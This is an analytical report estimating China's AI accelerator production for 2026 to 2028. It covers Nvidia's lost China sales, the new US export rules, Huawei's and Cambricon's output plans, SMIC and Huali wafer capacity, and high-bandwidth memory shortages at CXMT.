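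Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That was about 2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said shipments had ended, and the company's forecast of $130 billion in revenue for the next quarter excludes China (Wraight, 2026, *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*).

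Even these modest sales would be hard for Chinese foundries to replace. Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's newer B300 at roughly $40,000. The H200 probably costs less, so $2.4 billion would buy at least 60,000 of them if all of it were spent on chips. An H200 has about the same arithmetic performance as an H100, and about twice that of Huawei's Ascend 950. Replacing 60,000 H200s every quarter would therefore take 120,000 Ascend 950s, or about 1,600 wafers a month.

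### The loss of rented computing abroad

Chinese companies had a larger source of Nvidia computing in data centres outside China, mostly in Southeast Asia, where they could rent chips they were not allowed to import. In November 2026 the US moved to close this route. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around its chip controls (BIS, 2026).

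The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It took effect on 19 November. Data centres abroad must also identify the end users behind their Chinese customers, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), and chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face extra licensing.

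Jefferies expects the rule to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue in 2027, Technopolis News reports. That is four to five times what Huawei expected to earn from AI chips in 2026. If all the lost revenue were for B300s at $40,000 each, matching their rated computing power would take 7.4 to 10.5 million Ascend 950s, which would require about 25,000 to 35,000 wafers a month. This is an upper limit, since Nvidia's revenue includes networking equipment and some of the lost customers may not be Chinese. But even half as many wafers would use most of China's current advanced output, which Nikkei estimates at under 20,000 wafers a month.

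Most of this demand can't move to Chinese chips quickly. Companies rented Nvidia hardware abroad largely to train models, whereas the 950PR is mainly for inference, which means running finished models. In September Huawei's Eric Xu said supplies of the 950PR were limited and that large systems built from the 950DT, Huawei's training chip, were still in testing. Software is another obstacle. According to Epoch AI, Huawei engineers tried to help DeepSeek train a model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

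The rule also pushes more designers towards Chinese foundries. Foreign foundries and packaging companies must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI processor unless its designer has US approval, and the new rule gives them fewer ways to show that it isn't. AsiaOne reports that TSMC has since suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers and steered those designers towards 28nm and 40nm processes. This adds to demand for 7nm wafers in China even if buyers want the same number of accelerators.

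### Huawei's plans for 2026 and 2027

Forecasts of Huawei's 2026 output grew as its new chips approached production. In September 2025, people familiar with the company told Bloomberg that it planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. The plan called for up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend range, including 1.2 million for the 910Cs. These figures included dies already in stock and allowed for expected yields, so they don't show how many wafers Huawei intended to buy.

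By mid-2026, Huawei's plan centred on the Ascend 950. The company was aiming for 750,000 of the PR version, and Tom's Hardware expected even that to fall short of demand. The Wall Street Journal reported a target of 1.5 million Ascend accelerators of all types. Epoch AI's model also gives 1.5 million, made up of about 1.07 million 950s and 430,000 910Cs.

At two dies each, 1.5 million accelerators need 3 million dies, nearly twice the 1.6 million in Bloomberg's report. The 950's dies are smaller than the 910C's, so the later plan needs only about a third more silicon by area, assuming the dies in Bloomberg's report were all the size of the 910C's.

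Huawei's revenue forecast is harder to reconcile with these numbers. Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, based on orders it already had. That is an average of $8,000 each for 1.5 million accelerators. If the 320,000 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate sold for $20,000 each, the rest would average about $4,700, which seems too low. Later orders may have raised the revenue figure, Huawei may charge less than Epoch AI assumes, or it may have expected to ship fewer than 1.5 million accelerators.

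Huawei has brought forward the 960DT, its next training chip. In September 2026 it also moved the inference version, the 960PR, up by one quarter to the third quarter of 2027, according to 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026). AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) gives the same date. The company plans to release the 980 in 2029. Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports that Huawei admitted it could not make enough chips to meet demand.

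The faster roadmap could considerably increase demand for wafers. Huawei says the 960 doubles performance, but the chip will probably stay on N+3. Most of the improvement would then have to come from more silicon in each package. If a 960 used twice as much silicon as a 950, split into dies of the same size, each wafer would supply about 12 accelerators, and Huawei would need twice as many wafers to ship the same number.

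### Cambricon and the smaller designers

Cambricon is the only other designer with a widely reported target for 2026. It aims to ship 500,000 accelerators, more than three times its 2025 output. Up to 300,000 of them would be its most advanced models, the Siyuan 590 and 690. ByteDance accounts for more than half of its orders, according to Tom's Hardware.

That target is doubtful. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) argued that the company would struggle to get enough capacity on SMIC's N+2 process, and that mass production of the 690 might slip to the second half of 2026. Production takes eight months, so few chips from wafers started that late would be ready before 2027.

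TrendForce names six other designers that rely on N+2 for their best products: Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX, Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Huawei's HiSilicon. Their plans are less specific than Cambricon's:

- Alibaba intends to spend more on T-Head's chips in 2027, which gives T-Head a large customer within its own group.
- Tencent may buy more from Enflame, a designer it has invested in, although one of Reuters' sources expects Huawei to remain its largest domestic supplier.
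- MetaX began mass production of its C600 in May 2026, using an entirely Chinese manufacturing process, and is still designing its successor, the C700, according to Ma.
- Moore Threads has adapted its software for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, which should make its chips easier to sell.
- Biren and Baidu are both increasing production, Epoch AI says. Biren is also the designer that reportedly used Huali's line for a tape-out.

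ByteDance buys chips from Huawei and Cambricon and also plans to spend more on its own chips. Its orders could therefore shift between designers without changing the total number of wafers China needs.

### The plans in wafers

Huawei's 1.07 million Ascend 950s require about 2.14 million good dies. At 50 good dies per wafer, that is about 43,000 wafers a year, or 3,600 a month. If only 20% of the dies work, each wafer yields about 29 good dies and the requirement rises to 6,200 wafers a month. TrendForce's estimate of about 20% for N+3 yields supports the higher number, but TrendForce made it before the 950 entered volume production and did not specify a die size.

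The other rows in the table are rougher estimates. Huawei may build its 910Cs from stockpiled TSMC dies, which would require no new wafers. If SMIC made all of the dies at the 18% yield calculated earlier, the 910Cs would need about 5,000 wafers a month, possibly more than the 950s need.

For Cambricon, the higher estimate assumes each of the 500,000 accelerators has one die as large as the 910C's, with a yield of 20%. The lower estimate assumes the 200,000 less advanced chips use dies the size of the 950's, at 50 good dies per wafer. If each advanced chip has two large dies, the requirement would exceed both estimates. The last row assumes, without support from any published figure, that the remaining designers together ship as many accelerators as Cambricon plans to, with the same die sizes and yields.

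| Programme | Accelerators in 2026 | Lower estimate, wafers a month | Higher estimate, wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 1,070,000 | 3,600 | 6,200 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Cambricon | 500,000 | 1,900 | 2,600 |
| Other designers (assumed) | 500,000 | 1,900 | 2,600 |
| Total | 2,500,000 | 7,400 | 16,400 |

If one in five packages failed during assembly, the totals would rise to about 9,300 and 20,500. With an eight-month cycle, the wafers for these accelerators had to start between May 2025 and April 2026, so the table shows demand on SMIC before Huali's line was ready.

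Phone processors need the same production lines. If Huawei needed 30 million 7nm-class processors a year and each wafer yielded about 320 good ones, they would take another 7,800 wafers a month. Adding this to the totals in the table gives 15,000 to 24,000 wafers a month.

China would have little or nothing to spare if its output were just under 20,000 wafers a month, as Nikkei's sources suggest, but plenty if SMIC were making the 45,000 to 60,000 that SemiAnalysis estimates. The lower estimate fits designers' behaviour better, because Reuters' sources say domestic production can't keep up with demand, and Liang and Li count 15 chipmakers seeking SMIC's 7nm capacity. The comparison isn't conclusive, because yields may be worse than assumed here and the smaller designers may want far more than 500,000 accelerators.

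Shipment plans also understate what designers would make with unlimited capacity. A company that expects 1,000 wafers a month has no reason to promise customers the output of 3,000. Some plans may instead be too high, since designers competing for the same wafers can each assume they will get them.

Huali's capacity of 3,000 wafers a month is only 5% of SemiAnalysis's 2026 estimate for SMIC, but it equals 83% of the wafers needed for Huawei's 2026 output of 950s in the lower case and 48% in the higher one. These percentages assume that Huali's yields match SMIC's. They also use Huawei's needs in 2026, although Huali's line will supply accelerators only from 2027. Those needs will grow if the 960 uses more silicon.

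### Who would gain most from a second foundry

Smaller designers have the most to gain from each additional wafer. A company that wanted to ship 50,000 accelerators a year, each with one die the size of the 910C's, would need about 300 wafers a month at an 18% yield, or a tenth of the output of a line that makes 3,000 a month. Without those wafers, the company might have no product to sell. The same 300 wafers would raise Huawei's supply of 950s by 5% to 8%.

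The designers that have just lost access to TSMC are in the weakest position. They have to redesign their chips for a Chinese process anyway, so choosing Huali over SMIC would take little extra work, and at SMIC they would be new customers competing with Huawei. T-Head and Enflame have an advantage over other small designers because their backers, Alibaba and Tencent, can pay for capacity early and have their own data centres to fill.

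Cambricon could use the most capacity of any designer except Huawei. Its 2026 target would take roughly two thirds or more of a 3,000-wafer line. Its current chips are designed for N+2, one of the two processes that SMIC is reportedly licensing to Hua Hong. If Huali runs that process, Cambricon could move existing designs there, but no report has linked the two companies.

Huawei may still get most of the wafers, because it reportedly helped develop the process and it plans to move production to Huali. Smaller designers would then depend on the capacity Huawei freed at SMIC, but Huawei could easily use that capacity for the 960.

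## Memory as a limit on finished accelerators

More 7nm wafers give China more accelerators only if designers can also get high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to package with the dies. Analysts disagree about whether the wafers or the memory is scarcer. Liang and Li, like TrendForce, point to SMIC's limited 7nm capacity, while Epoch AI and Patel et al. point to HBM.

The number of HBM-based accelerators a designer can finish, A, is roughly

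A = p × min(L/2, M/m)

Each accelerator needs two good logic dies and a set number of working HBM stacks, which is eight for Huawei's 910C and four for its 950DT. The scarcer of these inputs limits how many accelerators a designer can package, and only a share of packages survive assembly. A designer with dies for 100,000 accelerators and memory for 60,000 can package at most 60,000, and more logic wafers would only add to its unused dies.

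### Why both shortages can be real

The competing claims rest on different comparisons. Liang and Li compare foundry capacity with design ability but not with memory. In December 2025, TrendForce gave SMIC's limited ability to expand as a reason Cambricon might miss its production target. It said export controls limited SMIC's imports of equipment and spare parts, and SMIC's switch to Chinese tools was making its production lines less stable.

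Patel and colleagues compared Huawei's supplies of dies and memory and found that memory was scarcer. Epoch AI assumes that HBM is the limit, so its model is not independent evidence of which is scarcer. Epoch notes that its figures for domestic output would be upper bounds if logic or packaging ran short first.

Each designer has its own supplies of dies and memory, so Huawei can be short of HBM while a smaller company is short of wafers, as may well have happened in late 2025. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million HBM stacks China had stockpiled. That would leave 2.6 million for everyone else, enough for 325,000 to 650,000 accelerators at four to eight stacks each. Cambricon, the largest of the other designers with a reported target, made fewer than 170,000 accelerators in 2025.

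By autumn 2026 the memory shortage had spread to smaller designers. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) says Chinese AI chipmakers were struggling to get enough advanced memory to raise output. Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had raised prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs rose. TrendForce reported that HBM on the grey market typically cost several times what buyers outside China paid. DIGITIMES also reported a memory shortage in October (Hess, *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, 2026).

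The most direct evidence about Huawei is a November report by The Information, cited in *HBM smuggling* (Stan 2026), that the company has told some clients to find their own HBM. This suggests that Huawei has logic dies waiting for memory, since a company short of dies would have little use for its customers' HBM. Huawei may also want customers to bear the cost and legal risk of grey-market purchases. A broker in Shenzhen quoted a price of about $4,000. If that is the price of one stack, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost about $16,000, most of the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for the whole accelerator.

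### The September 2025 forecast

The US announced controls on advanced HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimated that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates and 11.4 million in total. Other suppliers and routes brought China's stockpile to 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

In one forecast, Huawei's supply of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would run out by the end of 2025. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, would then produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C accelerators. Without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer than a million accelerators that year, although the forecast was that its supply of logic dies could support more than 5 million.

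The forecast of falling output looks wrong. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's production will rise from 800,000 accelerators in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026, which matches Huawei's reported shipment target. Some of the stockpile lasted into 2026, and smuggling continued. Huawei also designed the 950PR to use slower memory, which Patel and colleagues had considered unsuitable for running leading models at scale.

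Patel and colleagues' forecast for Chinese HBM has held up much better. If anything, they were too optimistic about CXMT. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM will go into about 240,000 of Huawei's accelerators in 2026. These are 950DTs, which need four stacks each, half as many as 910Cs, so they would contain about 960,000 stacks.

Patel and colleagues also estimated that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC in breach of US export controls, and they expected this stock to run out by about June 2026. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* describes a teardown that found both TSMC dies and Korean memory in the accelerator. Patel and colleagues' shipment figures for 2024 and 2025 account for roughly 2 million dies, so about 900,000 would have remained for 2026 even if all of those shipped had come from TSMC. That is just enough for the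 430,000 910Cs in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate, at two dies each. But if one in five packages failed, only about 440,000 dies would have remained, and SMIC would have had to supply the rest.

### How the 950PR avoids HBM

Huawei sells the 950 in two versions with the same logic dies. The 950DT has up to 144 GB of memory that delivers 4 terabytes a second. The 950PR has up to 128 GB that delivers 1.6 terabytes a second, half the rate of the older 910C.

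Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses something close to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM found in phones. In the purported photograph of the chip, the memory modules are too far from the logic dies to be HBM. CXMT already makes LPDDR in large quantities, and in September 2026 it announced two higher-capacity versions, as Ma reports. LPDDR also needs no stacking, which causes much of CXMT's trouble with HBM.

The lower bandwidth matters more when a language model writes its answer than when it processes the prompt. During prompt processing, called prefill, many calculations share each piece of data read from memory, so the arithmetic units stay busy even if the memory is slow. The model then writes its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time. During this stage, called decode, the chip has to read the model's weights again for every token. If a model needs 80 GB of weights per token, reading them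 takes 50 milliseconds on a 950PR and 20 on a 950DT, so a user would get at most 20 tokens a second from the 950PR and 50 from the 950DT.

Huawei therefore markets the 950PR for prefill and keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT. Buyers need both kinds of chip, so replacing every 950DT with a 950PR would slow their services.

TrendForce reports that Huawei calls both kinds of memory proprietary HBM and has named the 950PR's version HiBL 1.0. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* describes the memory on the first 950PR card as in-house but doesn't identify its manufacturer. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that Huawei was still shipping HBM in late November without naming a source. Epoch AI's reading fits the low bandwidth better, though Epoch AI also considers a custom design between LPDDR and HBM possible. If the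 950PR did use conventional HBM, its 750,000 planned units would require far more of it than analysts think Chinese companies can make.

### Epoch AI's model of 2026

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output by adding up the units each source of memory could support. The last column below converts those units into H100-equivalents using the model's performance ratios.

| Accelerator | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
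|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled HBM, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Nvidia's 5.9 million chips for the year come to 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4% as much computing power, or 6% at the extremes of the model's confidence intervals. The comparison uses theoretical arithmetic speed and ignores memory, so it counts a 950PR the same as a 950DT. It also leaves out Nvidia's better software.

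The 910C figure depends heavily on how the stockpile was divided. Huawei's assumed 80% share is 10.4 million stacks. Epoch AI subtracts the memory for about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, which would have used 7.6 million stacks if one package in five failed. The remaining 2.8 million would make another 280,000 910Cs. With a 70% share, the same calculation gives 150,000, and with 90% it gives 410,000.

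The figure for the other 150,000 910Cs depends on the smuggling estimate, which Epoch AI calls highly speculative. Huawei could have used smuggled HBM for some of its 2025 production and saved part of the stockpile for 2026. The estimate starts from the published revenue of two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, which allegedly helped smuggle HBM into China. Epoch AI treats their revenue above a normal level as proceeds from smuggling and divides it by $15 per gigabyte, or $360 for a 24 GB stack, to estimate the amount of memory. If the distributors charged twice that, the volume would be half as large. Prices appear to have risen well above $360, given the $4,000 quoted in Shenzhen, although that price includes middlemen's margins and dates from late 2026.

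Smuggling may also use routes that those two companies' accounts don't capture. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, describe intermediaries in third countries that ship partly assembled modules to China, where companies remove the HBM and package it with Chinese processors. Stan summarises a report by The Information of a similar smuggling method that uses decoy processors.

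If Huawei had only Chinese HBM and made no 950PRs, Nvidia would outproduce it nearly 200 times over in 2026. Epoch AI attributes a factor of 73 to Nvidia's larger supply of usable HBM and 2.7 to the greater computing power it pairs with each gigabyte. It expects the gap to narrow to about 100 times by 2028, with a factor of 11 from HBM supply and 9 from computing power per gigabyte. Huawei would then make just under a million H100-equivalents a year from Chinese HBM, about 1% of Nvidia's output. Even if it also smuggled in ten times that much HBM, for more than $40 billion, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

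### CXMT and the other Chinese suppliers

The forecasts for Chinese HBM depend mainly on CXMT. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafers for HBM at the end of 2025. They expect it to use 30,000 a month for HBM by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028.

CXMT makes less usable memory than its capacity suggests because its yields are low. Wang and colleagues assume that 35% of its DRAM dies for HBM3 are functional and that 70% of the stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25%. Stacking thin dies can crack or warp them, and one faulty die can ruin a stack. HBM3 is the generation before HBM3E, which accounts for most HBM revenue worldwide. In Zakaria's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (2025), some experts predicted that HBM3 yields would stay below 40% until the second half of 2026, partly because CXMT was adopting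 a new way of bonding the dies.

CXMT also has little commercial reason to hurry. Wang and colleagues say it gets more than three times as many bits per wafer from ordinary DRAM as from HBM, with much better margins, and the prospectus for its share listing doesn't mention HBM. Their forecast assumes the government will push CXMT to make more HBM.

CXMT had planned to launch HBM3 in the first half of 2026, but Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that it had not yet placed orders for mass production. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. However, Reuters reported in October 2026 that limited production would begin within two months, at a yield of 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at the market leader, SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed closer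 to HBM3.

These reports suggest that the figure of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM is too high for 2026. Downing wrote in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. With Epoch AI's five-month delay, wafers started in November would not become accelerators until about April 2027. If all 240,000 were delayed until 2027, Huawei's total for 2026 would fall to about 760,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.3% of Nvidia's.

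Other Chinese suppliers are unlikely to make up the difference soon. For its model, Epoch AI assumes that XMC, a smaller memory maker, produces a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. Huawei is also reportedly working with the DRAM maker SwaySure and the government on a 300 mm memory fab in Shenzhen (Li, 2026, *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence*). The fab is meant to ease the general DRAM shortage and may not make HBM.

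TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports that Huawei plans to present an HBM design with twice as many data pins per unit area as the chips Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce. More pins could raise the bandwidth of each stack, but a manufacturer still has to produce the stacks at an acceptable yield.

### When logic could become the limit again

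Epoch AI's estimate implies that one HBM wafer supplies memory for only about three 950DTs. If CXMT's HBM capacity grows evenly from 5,000 to 30,000 wafers a month during 2026, CXMT would start roughly 100,000 HBM wafers early enough for the accelerators that use them to be ready by December. Huawei's assumed share, including XMC's output, would be about 85,000 wafers, which would have to supply memory for 240,000 accelerators.

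At a 35% yield, a logic wafer supplies dies for 25 accelerators of the 950's size, or 20 after packaging losses. An HBM wafer supplies memory for far fewer, so China needs about seven HBM wafers for every logic wafer it uses for the 950DT.

The table below applies this ratio to the growth that Wang and colleagues forecast. It counts XMC's output as a tenth of CXMT's, keeps HBM yields constant, and uses 96 GB per accelerator, the smaller configuration that Epoch AI expects for 2026. The last two columns show how many 7nm-class wafers are needed to use all that memory.

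| Year accelerators are finished | CXMT's HBM wafers | Accelerators, all designers | Logic wafers a month, 35% yield | Logic wafers a month, 20% yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100,000 | 330,000 | 1,400 | 2,400 |
| 2027 | 390,000 | 1,270,000 | 5,200 | 9,300 |
| 2028 | 730,000 | 2,400,000 | 9,900 | 17,500 |

Memory will probably remain the tighter limit through 2027. Designers' shipment plans for 2026 required 7,400 to 16,400 logic wafers a month, as estimated earlier. If SMIC kept supplying that many, its output could roughly match the Chinese HBM available in 2027.

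Logic wafers could replace HBM as the limit on accelerator output in 2028. If CXMT doubled its HBM yield to about 50%, using all its HBM would take 20,000 to 35,000 logic wafers a month. Phone processors might need another 7,800, and accelerators with slower memory would need more. The total would exceed the 20,000 wafers a month that Nikkei's sources gave as the upper limit of China's advanced output in early 2026. But if China reached its target of 100,000 wafers a month, HBM would remain the limit.

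The length of the HBM shortage also depends on the design of future accelerators. A 950DT with 144 GB uses 50% more memory for the same logic, so a shift to that version would prolong the shortage. Epoch AI notes that if Huawei instead paired more logic with each gigabyte, the bottleneck could move from memory to SMIC's wafers. Successful smuggling of HBM would have the same effect.

### What Huali's wafers could still do

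At 3,000 wafers a month and a 35% yield, Huali could supply enough dies each year for about 730,000 accelerators the size of the 950, after packaging losses. If all of them were 950DTs with 96 GB, they would need about 20,000 HBM wafers a month, two thirds of CXMT's forecast capacity at the end of 2026. SMIC's customers would compete for the same memory. Huali would therefore add few HBM-based accelerators in 2027 unless SMIC's output was too low to use the available HBM.

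Huawei could put the dies into 950PRs instead. Huali's 730,000 would nearly match the 750,000 950PRs planned for 2026, so 950PR production could almost double if CXMT had enough LPDDR to spare. This is probably the quickest way for Huali to raise the number of finished accelerators. But the extra chips would suit prefill better than decode, and demand for them could weaken if buyers couldn't get enough 950DTs to go with them.

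Once its stock of TSMC dies runs out, Huawei will need Chinese foundries to make every die, which gives the line another use. Huali could make about 1.8 million good dies of the 950's size a year. Most would go into newer accelerators rather than 910Cs, because Epoch AI also expects the stockpiled memory that suits the 910C to run out in 2026.

If Huali took over some of Huawei's accelerator work, SMIC could use the freed wafers for products that need no HBM. With 3,000 wafers a month, SMIC could make about 11 million more phone processors a year. Cambricon or another small designer could also take the capacity, but it would need its own HBM. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei takes 70% of CXMT's HBM in 2027. The remaining 30% would be enough for about 350,000 accelerators with 96 GB each for all other designers. Cambricon alone wanted to ship 500,000 in 2026.

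Huawei can also store dies until it has memory for them, as it did with those from TSMC. The 950PR and 950DT use the same logic die, so Huali can start a wafer before Huawei chooses between them. Huawei can decide when the dies are ready for packaging, based on how much HBM it has by then.
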